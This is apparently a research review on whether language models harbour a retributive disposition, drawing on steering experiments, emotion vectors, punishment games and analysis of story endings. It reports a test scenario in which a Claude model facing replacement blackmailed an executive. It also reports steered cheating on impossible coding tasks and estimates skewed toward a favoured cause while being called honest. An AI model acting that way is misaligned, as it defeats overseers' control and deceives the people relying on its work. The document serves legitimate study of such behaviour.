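new activations = old activations + α × (average for motive − average for opposite)

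Steering Gemma towards intent to harm with α = 0.88 raised its average rating of that motive from 0.70 points below people's to the same level. Its rating of self-interest also came within 0.06 points of theirs. However, its rating of concern for others rose from 0.53 to 0.78 points above people's. Steering towards self-interest raised its rating of concern for others to 1.15 points above people's.

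Reducing the overstated virtues was harder, and no single adjustment reproduced the human pattern. Steering away from duty hardly changed the duty rating until α reached about 0.8, after which it dropped steeply. By the time the duty rating matched people's, Gemma's rating of concern for others was 0.81 points too low. Steering away from concern for others made that rating match people's but pushed both malevolent ratings even further below people's.

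Wu and Shi conclude that the directions affect good and bad motives as groups, but this doesn't explain why a push towards malice raises Gemma's ratings of kindness. Pushes towards bad motives also raised ratings of concern, and the push away from concern lowered ratings of bad motives, so the directions might partly control how readily Gemma agrees with any statement. Steering shows that these directions influence the ratings, but not that each one represents a single motive.

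### How far the result reaches

The internal measurements come from one open model with 12 billion parameters. The Claude models gave similar ratings, but Wu and Shi had no access to their activations, so they couldn't check whether the ratings arise in the same way. A linear probe also reads only one direction, so it could miss malice that Gemma represents in a more complicated form.

Wu and Shi had also planned to test whether post-training teaches Gemma to withhold malice, by checking whether the internal reading exceeds the rating by more in the finished model than in its base model. The comparison was uninformative because the base model barely used the rating scale. Its average ratings differed by at most half a point between texts that stated a motive and texts that stated the opposite, while the finished model's differed by more than two points. The base model's internal readings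 of intent to harm were no higher than the finished model's, so there is no sign that post-training erased a stronger tendency to see malice. However, only two layers passed the checks for this reading.

The task is also very different from writing fiction. Gemma judged a man who had done something most people approve of, while a model writing a villain's story has to invent malicious acts and sustain them over many pages. Danilov and colleagues found that few features were active in a small model both when it answered as the assistant and when it wrote a story, so a result about judging people may not carry over to storytelling.

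### The case for a mask

The opposing view is that post-training leaves unwanted structure in the model and only blocks its effect on the output. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) presented an early version of this view in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They used preference training to make GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, less toxic. Its toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the parts of the network that promote toxic words hardly changed. The model had learned to avoid activating them, and Lee and colleagues could easily switch them back on.

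The best recent evidence concerns politics. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) trained a probe on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B. Given the start of a sentence about the conservative Heritage Foundation, the base model continued in the foundation's own voice, while the post-trained model called it a conservative think tank and listed its positions. Tam then steered both models along directions for partisan rhetoric. The base model's text became partisan but the post-trained model's stayed balanced, even though steering had moved the activations of both by the same amount. Tam concludes that post-training leaves the partisan structure intact but cuts its link to the output.

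*Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a related finding that, in three small models, the tendency to attribute a mind to themselves could change separately from the ability to work out what others think. Safety training can therefore discourage a model from describing itself as conscious without making it worse at understanding people.

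Much of this evidence shows that an ability survives training, but not that the model is withholding anything. A model may be able to represent malice and still not do so on a given occasion. In GPT-2, the toxic components were intact but less active. In Llama, Tam found five features for partisan policy content, none of which was active in the finished model on any of 84 test prompts. As far as those features show, the finished model was not forming partisan arguments on ordinary prompts and then leaving them out of its answers. Gemma's malice looks similar, since it is weak by default and easy to bring out with a grudge.

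Tam's steering experiment is better evidence for withholding, because steering changed the representation but not the text. If post-training had cut malice off from Gemma's output in the same way, steering towards malice should not have changed Gemma's ratings in Wu and Shi's experiment, but it raised them to the human level. Tam also measured free text, whereas Wu and Shi measured a single digit. Nobody has yet steered a model towards malice while it writes a story and compared the result with its base version.

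### Directions for evil, spite and revenge

Other researchers have looked for directions that correspond to whole character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes persona vectors, which researchers can extract automatically from a plain description of a trait such as "evil". Adding the vector to a model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens it. Researchers can also use the vectors to flag training examples that are likely to shift a model's character, including some that ordinary content filters miss. An "evil" vector is evidence that a model can represent evil and act on it, but it doesn't establish that the vector is active whenever the model writes a gentle story.

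In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, including "vengeful", "vindictive" and "spiteful". For each word, Claude wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, without naming the emotion. The researchers computed a vector for each emotion by averaging Claude's activations over its stories and subtracting the average for all the emotions.

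Sorting the vectors into ten groups put "vengeful", "vindictive" and "spiteful" with "proud", "smug" and "triumphant" rather than with "angry" and "hateful". This resembles Nozick's idea that an avenger takes pleasure in the other person's suffering. But the grouping may only reflect how Claude writes avengers, and a different number of groups could have split the words differently.

Post-training seems to make Claude less spiteful internally as well as in what it writes. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the base and post-trained models just before the assistant's reply, using prompts that included emotionally difficult ones. The overall pattern of emotions was similar in both models, with correlations of 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for difficult ones. But the "spiteful" vector was less active after post-training, as were "playful" and "enthusiastic", while "brooding" and "gloomy"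 were more active. The drop in "spiteful" activity fits the view that malice is missing from the model better than the view that it is withheld.

An active "vengeful" vector wouldn't show that the assistant wants revenge, because Claude uses the same emotion vectors for the assistant, the user and fictional characters. These vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, so the "vengeful" vector should be active while Claude writes a cheated partner's threats, even if it is inactive when Claude answers as itself.

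Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for emotions that a situation implies but a speaker doesn't show. They extracted "deflection" vectors from model-written dialogues in which, for example, an employee desperate after missing a promotion calmly tells a coworker that the person who got it will do well. The vector for deflected anger became active when users criticized Claude and it replied calmly, but not when users described an injustice, such as a swindler taking a grandmother's life savings. In those cases Claude expressed its negative reaction openly. This is evidence against hidden anger at wrongdoers, although anger is not the same as a wish for revenge. Steering with the deflection vectors mostly made characters deny their feelings. The vectors therefore seem to represent the denial more than the emotion behind it, so their activity in response to criticism doesn't reveal a hidden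 grudge.

Other experiments in the same work show why calm text is not conclusive. Steering Claude towards desperation made it cheat much more often on impossible programming tasks, sometimes with no sign of desperation in its writing. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that future training against expressing negative emotions could teach a model to conceal them, though they did not observe this.

Artificially adding anger did affect how Claude treated someone who had threatened it. In a test scenario, an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 played a company's AI assistant that learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. A little added anger made the model blackmail the executive more often. With a lot of added anger, it wrote "Let him BURN" and told the whole company about the affair, which hurt the executive but gave up the leverage that might have saved the assistant.

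## Whether models punish wrongdoers in economic games

In an economic game, a language model decides for itself whether to punish a wrongdoer. The model holds some points, is told that another player has behaved badly, and can give up some of its points to take points away from that player. When a model writes a story in which a cheat goes to jail, it gives up nothing, and a judge in the story does the punishing. A retributive disposition should show even when punishing requires a sacrifice and brings no future benefit, so a game with those conditions tests for it more directly than a story does.

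### What paying to punish leaves open

A person who spends 5 points on punishment takes home less money, but a model receives no money either way. A model that spends points freely may therefore have a strong tendency to punish, or it may just ignore points. One check is whether the same model holds on to its points in other games.

Desert is also hard to tell apart from deterrence. Experimenters usually try to exclude deterrence by having strangers meet only once, so that punishing someone can't improve how that person later treats the punisher. But the punisher may be following a general rule that people should punish cheats so that fewer people cheat, and that rule aims at deterrence even if applying it once deters nobody. The same problem arises with people. *Retributive Sentiments Track Both Deterrent and Compensatory Concerns* (2026) reports that people's wish for retribution tracks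 concerns about both deterrence and compensation, in a small-scale society as well as in a Western-style sample. People also differ in why they pay to punish, which is the subject of *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani, 2026).

Another problem is that economists have run these games for decades and published the results, so a model may punish because it is imitating the participants, who usually punish.

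### Punishing a one-point shortfall

In third-party punishment, someone pays to punish a person who treated another person unfairly. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 model agents with 1,159 people in such a game. One player keeps 15 to 20 of 30 points and gives the rest to a second player, who has no say. An observer with 10 points then either accepts the split or pays to reduce the first player's earnings to zero. Punishing costs the observer 0 to 9 points and doesn't change the second player's points. In the main study, the agents and 1,017 of the people each played 60 rounds, one for every combination of six splits and ten prices, with new players each time.

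The agents were 1,017 copies each of GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each copy received the age, gender and psychological test scores of one human participant and answered as that person. People punished in 35% of rounds, o3-mini in 68%, DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, DeepSeek-V3 in 82% and GPT-3.5 in 86%. The models' rates were about the same or higher without the personal details, so the assigned characters probably don't explain them.

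The mildest unfair split is 16 to 14, which leaves the second player one point short of an equal share. If punishing costs 5 points, these are the outcomes:

| | Divider | Second player | Observer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 16 | 14 | 10 | 40 |
| Punish | 0 | 14 | 5 | 19 |

Punishing a shortfall of one point destroys 21 points and gains the second player nothing. It also widens the gap between the first two players from 2 points to 14. Even after a split of 20 to 10, punishing leaves a gap of 10. So a wish to even out these two players' earnings can't explain the punishment.

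The study's detailed regression results imply these approximate punishment rates:

| | Equal split, free to punish | 16 to 14, free to punish | 16 to 14, price of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 39% | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42% | 70% | 83% |
| o3-mini | 1% | 99% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 99% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% | 98% | 86% |

People punished more as the split became more unfair. When punishing was free, they did so 39% of the time for a 16–14 split and about 84% of the time for a 20–10 split, which is not far below the models' rates. The models differed from people mainly when the split was only slightly unfair or punishing was expensive.

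DeepSeek-V3 behaved almost as if it followed a rule to punish every unequal split, whatever the cost, and never punish an equal one. Following that rule would mean punishing in 50 of the 60 rounds, or 83%.

The model may have taken the rule from its instructions, which described an exactly equal split as possibly fair and added, "Other allocations are not absolutely fair." If the model used this sentence as its standard, it would have no basis for distinguishing a split of 16 to 14 from one of 20 to 10. People received similar instructions and still responded gradually, so the sentence can't account for the whole difference, but it may explain why the models' jump came at the first unequal split.

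Price also had less influence on the models. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the choices and estimated how much each factor contributed to its predictions. Price made up 31% of the total contribution for people and between 11% and 28% for the models. GPT-3.5 punished more often as the price rose. However, this comparison depends on the personalities assigned to the models. Without them, price made up 44% for o3-mini, more than for people.

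The study's odds ratio for DeepSeek-V3, printed as 8.4, is wrong. The ratio compares a model's odds of punishing with people's, and 8.4 would make DeepSeek-V3 the closest to people of the four models. *Outraged AI* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a version from December 2025, repeats the 8.4. An odds ratio should equal e raised to the power of the regression coefficient, and DeepSeek-V3's coefficient of 18.33 gives about 91 million. The ratios for the other three models match their coefficients. The 91 million isn't informative either, because a coefficient this large usually means that the choices were too predictable for the regression to estimate it properly. The plain rates of 82% and 35% are a better comparison.

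The game can't test whether models punish in proportion to the wrong, because an observer can only take all 16 points or none. Most defenders of retribution would probably call it excessive to take all 16 from someone who kept one too many. The models chose the full penalty over none, but they might have chosen a much smaller one if they could.

### What asking about feelings does

In *Outraged AI*, models and people reported how pleasant and how intense their feelings were, on scales from −100 to 100, after seeing the split and again after choosing. The models gave more unpleasant ratings than people did for unfair splits. Among these splits, more unpleasant ratings went with more punishment, strongly for o3-mini (a correlation of −0.73) and weakly for people (−0.19).

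Liu and colleagues ran the game again without asking about feelings, to test whether reporting them affected the choices. Both people and models punished more when they had to report feelings. The increase was larger for GPT-3.5 and the two DeepSeek models than for people, while o3-mini's increase was about the same as people's.

They conclude that models use something like emotion to guide their decisions. A simpler explanation is that once a model has written a rating of "very unpleasant", punishment is a more likely continuation, just as an arrest is more likely in a story that introduces an auditor on its first page. A second group of people solved maths problems instead of reporting their feelings and did not punish more as a result, but models were not given this control task.

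The prompt may also have suggested the answer. Its formatting example had an unpleasant rating of −33, a choice to punish, and then a pleasant rating of 24. Apart from GPT-3.5, the models tended to report feeling better after punishing, but they could have copied this from the example.

### Reasoning models don't always punish less

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested whether models punish less when they reason before answering. It compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies, running each game 100 times per model without assigning personalities.

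In the third-party game, everyone starts with 100 points. Player B takes points from player C, which leaves B with 130 and C with 50. The model can give up 6 points to remove 30 from B. In the second-party game, the model is the victim. It gives its partner 50 points, which are doubled in the transfer, and the partner gives nothing back, which leaves the partner with 200 and the model with 50. The model can again give up 6 points to remove 30 from the partner.

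| Punished, out of 100 | Model is the victim | Someone else is the victim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79 | 100 |

Reasoning was associated with less third-party punishment in OpenAI and Google models but slightly more in DeepSeek models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also punished more as a third party when it reasoned first. When the model itself was the victim, reasoning was associated with less punishment in all four families. Li and Shirado interpret the OpenAI results as a shift toward self-interest, because a player who wants only points should never give up points to punish a stranger. They acknowledge that the effect varies with the game and the model family.

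GPT-4o's choices don't look like revenge. It nearly always paid to punish B for wronging C but seldom paid to punish a partner who had wronged it, although the price and the penalty were the same. The wrongs differed, though, because B took something while the partner only failed to give.

DeepSeek-R1 provides the best evidence that a model can value points and still spend them to punish. It never contributed in a public goods game, never cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma, and gave a stranger an average of 28 of its 100 points. Yet it spent 6 points to punish B every time. Neither indifference to points nor plain self-interest explains all of these choices.

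It is less clear whether B really suffers in this game, because losing 30 points returns B to the 100 that everyone started with. In a story, this would count as defeat rather than punishment. GPT-4o's stories might show the same preference, but the closest evidence comes from the smaller model gpt-4o-mini, whose stories mostly end in reconciliation.

### Punishing the generous

Some models punish the players who behaved best. The evidence comes from public goods games, in which four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player. A contributed token earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the contributor, so each player earns the most by contributing nothing while the others contribute. After seeing the contributions, players can pay 1 token to remove 3 from another player.

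When people play, the option to punish usually raises contributions, because players who contribute little are punished. Some people instead punish those who contributed more than others, which economists call antisocial punishment.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran this game with six sizes of the open model family Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. For each size, Teo calculated how much the punishment a player received changed with each extra token they contributed. The 1.5, 7 and 14 billion models punished high contributors more (+0.62, +0.54 and +0.41 respectively). The change was close to zero for the 0.5 and 3 billion models. Only the 32 billion model punished low contributors more (−0.25).

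Retaliation doesn't explain the models' antisocial punishment, though it often explains people's. How much punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to how much it dealt out in the next. The 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models also punished high contributors in the first round, before any agent had been punished.

A small model may also have misunderstood the task. The prompt lists how much each player contributed and asks for a number from 0 to 10 for each player. A model that gives bigger numbers to players who contributed more would look antisocial, even if it was copying numbers or treating the points as a reward. Teo did not test this, but he did try four names for the penalty (punishment, deduction, fee and points), and the amount of targeting changed substantially depending on the name.

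The 7-billion-parameter model's results also depend on which rounds are counted. It targeted low contributors in the first round (−0.54) but high contributors over the whole game (+0.54). The software recorded zero punishment when it couldn't find a number in a reply, so the punishment total is probably too low. Teo treats the targeting as a secondary finding that needs replication.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) used nearly the same game with open models from several families. For the median model, agents paid to punish others in 97% of runs. A run counts if any of the four agents punishes anyone in any of the ten rounds, so a high percentage doesn't mean that punishment was frequent. Median spending on punishment was 2.5 points per agent per round. Two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, never punished anyone.

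The punishment didn't work as it does with people. Contributions in the last round fell significantly in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, and the models that spent the most on punishment tended to have the largest falls. Antisocial punishment could produce this pattern by discouraging the most generous players, but so could punishment handed out at random, and the overall spending figures don't show which occurred.

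### Why the studies disagree

DeepSeek-V3 punished nearly every unfair divider, o1 spared about two in five takers, and a small Qwen model punished generous players. These results need not conflict, because the studies used different games, prompts, model sizes and model families. Comparisons within single studies provide evidence that each of these differences can affect the results.

- *Game.* GPT-4o punished 13 times out of 100 in one of Li and Shirado's games and 98 times in another. Their third-party prompt names the player who took the points and offers a single penalty. In a public goods game, a model has to work out whether anyone did wrong, who it was and how much to take from each player.
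- *Model family.* In the game where GPT-4o punished 13 times, Gemini 2.0 Flash punished 100 times with the same prompt. 404 Media's *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say* describes a similar contrast in a repeated game, where Anthropic's model was the most forgiving after a betrayal and OpenAI's came next.
- *Size.* The Qwen 2.5 models punished different targets depending on their size. There was no steady trend, so size alone doesn't predict whom a model will punish.
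- *Prompt.* Just swapping the order in which a prompt listed the two options lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points, as Bin Tareaf found.

Prompts also give models different goals. Li and Shirado told their models that the preferable strategy was uncertain. In a punishment game from *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), the prompt states that the player's "sole objective" is to maximize its own score. A model that follows that instruction should punish only when it expects punishing to raise its score, so its restraint would be weak evidence of how it behaves without the instruction.

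In the public goods games, a player can profit from punishing a low contributor because the same players stay together for ten rounds, and the low contributor might contribute more later. The other players would benefit too, without paying for the punishment. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) calls this a second-order dilemma, since everyone would rather someone else paid. Punishment in the final round is better evidence of retribution, because nobody can respond to it.

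Models' behavior can also depend on the size of the stakes and on whether the opponent is a human or an AI. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) varied both and found that models behaved differently from one another, but predictably once these conditions were known.

Both 2026 public goods studies tested small open models, not leading commercial ones. The results for larger models come from systems released in 2025 or earlier.

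### Are models copying published experiments?

Bin Tareaf used the ultimatum game to test for imitation. In this game, a proposer offers a responder a share of 100 points. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything, so a responder who rejects 20 points loses those 20 and the proposer loses 80. People often reject offers below about a third of the total.

In a modified version, the responder received 40 points for rejecting an offer. A responder that maximizes its points should reject any offer below 40, while one that follows the human pattern should still start accepting offers at about a third of the total. The two strategies therefore give different responses to offers of 33 and 37.

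Only one of the 12 models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, put its threshold in the right place for the new payoffs. It was also the only model in the set trained to reason. It accepted offers of 40 or more, and over 95% of the time it rejected offers up to 37. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. Bin Tareaf considers this the clearest case of a memorized threshold. That is odd because Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the original game, where a memorized one should have been easiest to recall.

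Other models seemed neither to respond to the payoffs nor to reproduce the human result. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 rejected almost every offer in the original game, including equal splits. These two models would look very punitive if we counted only rejections, but they treated fair offers much like unfair ones.

### Desert or consequences

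*Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) was an early attempt to see how models choose the size of a punishment. Chan, Riché and Clifton wrote scenarios in which someone breaks an agreement or harms another person without justification. In one, a knight disobeys the ruler he swore to obey. The model then picks a punishment that is harsh, proportionate or lenient compared with the harm, without having to give anything up to punish. They tested GPT-3 and UnifiedQA, which are now very old.

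Chan and colleagues' design deals with the problem of offering only one penalty, but it can't separate desert from consequences. Retributivists want punishment to be proportionate because that is what the wrongdoer deserves. Chan and colleagues instead argue for proportion because a lenient punishment may not deter and a harsh one does more harm than deterrence requires. A model that picks the proportionate option could be following either argument.

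Sentencing studies have the same difficulty. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than individual judges' sentences were. This suggests that models can choose a conventional sentence when given a full range of options. But human sentences can reflect desert, deterrence and public safety at once, and a model can match the average without having any of these aims.

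The reasons models give have not been very informative so far. Liu and colleagues sorted the common words in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning into emotion, fairness, cost and other. Compared with people's explanations, R1's reasoning contained relatively more words about emotion and fewer about fairness, but its prompt had asked it to rate its emotions, so it had to write about them. None of the categories covered desert or deterrence, so the analysis can't show whether R1 treated punishment as deserved or as a warning to others.

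A better test would vary whether anyone learns of the punishment. In one version, future dividers would learn that the observer had punished an unfair split. In the other, nobody would learn of it, and the divider would blame the lost points on a computer error. A model that punishes for deterrence should give up far fewer points to punish in the secret version, while one that punishes because the divider deserves to lose points should give up about the same number in both. Letting the observer choose the size of the penalty would also help, as would including some rounds in which the divider had earned the larger share by doing more of the work. A model that had only learned to punish unequal splits would punish those dividers too.

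## Whether stories reveal a retributive disposition

Economic games let a model punish someone at its own expense, but they are artificial. Stories are easier to collect and closer to what users ask for. If the endings a model writes showed whether it has a retributive disposition, researchers could skip the games. The argument that they do show this has four premises:

1. Models reproduce punishment plots that they learned from fiction.
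2. They do so because they prefer that wrongdoers suffer, and not only because they know how such stories usually go.
3. The preference belongs to the assistant, and not to an author or a character that the model is simulating.
4. The preference guides the model's choices when those choices have real effects.

If all four are true, a model that keeps writing stories in which cheats go to jail has a retributive disposition. If any of the last three is false, a model that would never give up a point to punish anyone could write the same stories.

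Psychologists have inferred people's dispositions from the stories they tell since the 1930s. In the Thematic Apperception Test, someone looks at pictures of ambiguous social situations and makes up a story about each. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) describes the test's underlying assumption that people put their own unconscious thoughts and conflicts into the stories they invent. Clinicians still use the test, although its lack of standardization makes results hard to compare and lowers its reliability.

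In *GenPT*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapted the test for models that play an assigned person, such as someone seeking help for depression. They generated new pictures, since models may have seen the classic ones in training, and had other models score the stories. When they framed the task to invite socially desirable answers, questionnaire results shifted in a consistent direction, while responses to the pictures and similar prompts did not. But the profiles in the prompts already described the people whose traits the test was meant to find, and the stories reflected those people. A retributive disposition in the assistant itself would have to show in its stories without a prompt describing it.

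### Knowing the genre and liking the ending

Models plausibly reproduce punishment plots, but nobody has counted how often they do. The closest evidence is a set of small-town stories that gpt-4o-mini wrote without being asked for a villain. A prompt about a fraud may well produce a punishment plot, so we will assume here that it does.

Suppose a user asks a model for a revenge tragedy and the result is superb. A cheated partner spends five acts ruining the man who robbed her. Every step of her plan makes sense, and when he finally dies, the reader is glad and then slightly ashamed. The user's choice of genre determined that ending. The model evidently understands humiliation and the genre, and it can follow a request. A skilled model with no wish to see anyone suffer could write the same play, and would write it better than a vengeful model without the skill.

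Evidence of a retributive disposition should come from the choices that the user left open, rather than from what the user requested. If a user asks for a play in which a character's partner dies for committing fraud, for example, the model still has to decide whether the partner's brother, who only kept quiet about it, dies too. Genre also influences these choices, so they may not reflect the model's disposition.

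Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three text-based investigation games with the same stages, limits and four kinds of action (reading, talking, testing and moving). Only the story differed. The player investigated a disease outbreak on an island, a computer fault in a company or a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion. Three models played 1,890 sessions with ten assigned personalities. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the personality did. Models talked most in the medical game, read most in the computer game and ran the most tests in the mansion game.

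These habits did not always help. In two of the three models, running more tests in the mansion was associated with less success. If a detective story can make a model run tests that don't help, it can presumably also make a model arrest the culprit, regardless of the model's own disposition.

However, there is good evidence that a model's preferences can influence the text it generates. When a coin flip would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually predicted the side that led to the harmless task. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test on the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 400 messages that varied the tasks, their order and the side of the coin. Nearly all the base models gave close to even odds. After post-training, Qwen 2.5 14B gave the harmless task a probability of about 83%,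 and Llama 3.1 8B about 54%. One small model, Gemma 3 4B, slightly favored the harmful task.

Nguyen also asked six of the post-trained models directly which task they would rather do. The harmful tasks that a model least preferred in its answers tended to be the ones it biased the coin against most (pooled correlation of 0.62). Genre is a poor explanation for this, because the base models were trained on the same fiction and barely biased the coin.

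In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found similar effects in answers to practical questions. In one test, the user asks how many spots all living giraffes have in total and adds that a good cause will receive a donation if the estimate falls on a certain side of a threshold. In one run, the estimate had to be no higher than 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, then revised its estimate to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. The summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the current number as honest. In another test, a user who wanted a tiebreaker asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked activities they had said they preferred.

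So the second premise could be true of a model that prefers wrongdoers to suffer, since a preference can affect supposedly neutral estimates or random choices. But these experiments measured preferences for harmless tasks, good causes and pleasant activities, so they don't show whether models have a preference for punishment.

### What an ending is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a comeuppance ending should change anyone's mind. Let D mean that the model has a retributive disposition and E that it wrote a certain kind of ending. Then

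P(D | E) = P(E | D) × P(D) / [P(E | D) × P(D) + P(E | not D) × P(not D)]

All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that before reading any stories, someone gives the disposition a probability of 0.2. The model then writes a crime story in which the cheat goes to jail. A model with the disposition would end the story this way 90% of the time, but a model without it would do so 80% of the time, because crime stories usually end like that. The new probability is

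0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 = 0.22

The ending has hardly changed anything. Now suppose that the user asks for a gentle bedtime story about a fox who steals a pie. Readers expect the fox to say sorry and get a slice. Instead, without any hint from the user, the fox loses his tail in a trap and the narrator remarks that he had it coming. If a model with the disposition would write this half of the time and one without it 10% of the time, the result is

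0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.10 / 0.18 = 0.56

The fox's tail is better evidence than the jail sentence, although it is a milder punishment, because fewer models without the disposition would have written it. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the punishment's likelihood with the disposition to its likelihood without it, which is 5 for the fox's tail and only 1.125 for the jail sentence.

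We can tell how strongly a large collection of crime stories supports a retributive disposition only if we know how often models without the disposition end such stories in comeuppance. Suppose the probability that a model has the disposition starts at 0.2, and that models with it end 90% of crime stories in comeuppance, while models without it end 80% that way. If 90 out of 100 stories end in comeuppance, and each counts as a separate piece of evidence, the probability rises to about 0.91. But if models without the disposition also end 90% of crime stories this way, the same 100 stories leave the probability at 0.2. More stories give a better estimate of how often this model writes such endings, but not of how often a model without the disposition would. Estimating that would take a model known to lack the disposition, and nobody has one.

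### Whose preference it would be

The third premise is that if a model's endings do reflect a preference for punishment, that preference is the assistant's. Some theories of language models imply that it might not be anyone's.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre. Unlike an actor in a scripted play, who knows which character he is playing, a model keeps open a range of characters that fit the text so far, and each new word narrows the range. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object at the start, but a model can answer every question without having picked one. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

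"Role Play with Large Language Models" argues that a chatbot plays parts it learned from the fiction in its training data. A conversation that resembles a love triangle can lead it to play the rejected lover, and presumably a conversation about a betrayal can lead it to play the avenger. Nobody with an agenda is behind these parts, since a chatbot is "role-play all the way down". If so, only the characters want things, in the way that fictional characters do, and the question of whether the model itself wants the cheat to suffer has no answer.

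Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models. Marks and colleagues keep much of that account in their persona selection model, but they give one character, the assistant, a special place. A base model can play many possible assistants, including helpful, rude and manipulative ones. Each post-training example acts as evidence about which of them is speaking, so assistants who would have given the trained answer become more probable and the others less so. On this theory, it makes sense to ask what the assistant prefers, just as it makes sense to ask what Hamlet wants.

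The theory also suggests a defense of the third premise. When a user asks an assistant for a story, the assistant is the author. The judge who jails the cheat is a character, but the assistant chose to include a judge. However, a model may largely stop representing the assistant once it starts narrating, which would weaken this defense. Danilov and colleagues found that features for the assistant's traits were almost entirely inactive while a small model wrote stories.

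Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the assistant accounts for everything a model does. The possibilities they consider range from a model that has its own goals and uses the assistant as a mask to one that resembles an operating system, running the assistant without any goals of its own. One possibility in between is that the model simulates a whole narrative in which the assistant is one character.

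Each view explains the coin flips differently. The model itself may have taken on the assistant's preferences, the assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, or the model may have learned to predict texts in which things go the way the assistant would like. In the last case, the model would write a crime story as if its author preferred the same endings as the assistant.

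Nguyen's results don't separate these explanations, but they do show that changing the assistant changes what the model predicts in text written by someone else. Some publicly available versions of the Llama and Qwen models had extra training on bad advice, such as risky financial tips, and this training covered only the assistant's replies to ordinary questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, two of the three kinds of bad advice made the coin favour the harmful task, and the third removed the tilt. In the larger Qwen models, the tilt shrank but stayed positive. These results make it more plausible that a retributive assistant would write retributive plots. Inferring a retributive assistant from such plots, however, still requires ruling out their other possible causes.

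In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the character's influence on actions from the model's. They stopped 40 stories and scripts a little past the middle and had six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play the characters from there. At each of 3,846 decisions, the same model also chose an action without the character's personality, with only the character's name, location and remembered facts. A judge model rated every action on a five-step scale from giving way to crossing a line, with the last step covering force, threats, coercion, theft and deception.

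The characters were interviewed during the story to check that each one still had the right personality. In about three-quarters of the 2,824 decisions that passed this check, the model without the personality chose a level of force that the character would have accepted. When a character's profile called for crossing a line, the models crossed it 80% of the time with the full profile and 66% of the time without the personality.

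A model playing an avenger might therefore strike even if nobody had described the character as vengeful. This counts against the objection that a character's violence reflects only the character, but it doesn't show that the violence reflects the assistant. The plot remains when the personality description is removed, and in stories, something usually happens after a woman finds her partner's forged invoices. Zhang and colleagues tested no base models, so they can't tell how much of this default comes from assistant training and how much from fiction.

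### From the page to conduct

The last premise, that the preference guides choices with real effects, separates a retributive disposition from a habit of writing retributive stories. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the distinction between playing a part and acting for real becomes less clear once a chatbot can send emails. If a model playing the cheated partner has access to the man's bank account and empties it, he loses his money whether or not anyone sincerely wanted him to. That is a good reason to be careful with roles, but it isn't evidence that the assistant would empty the account without one.

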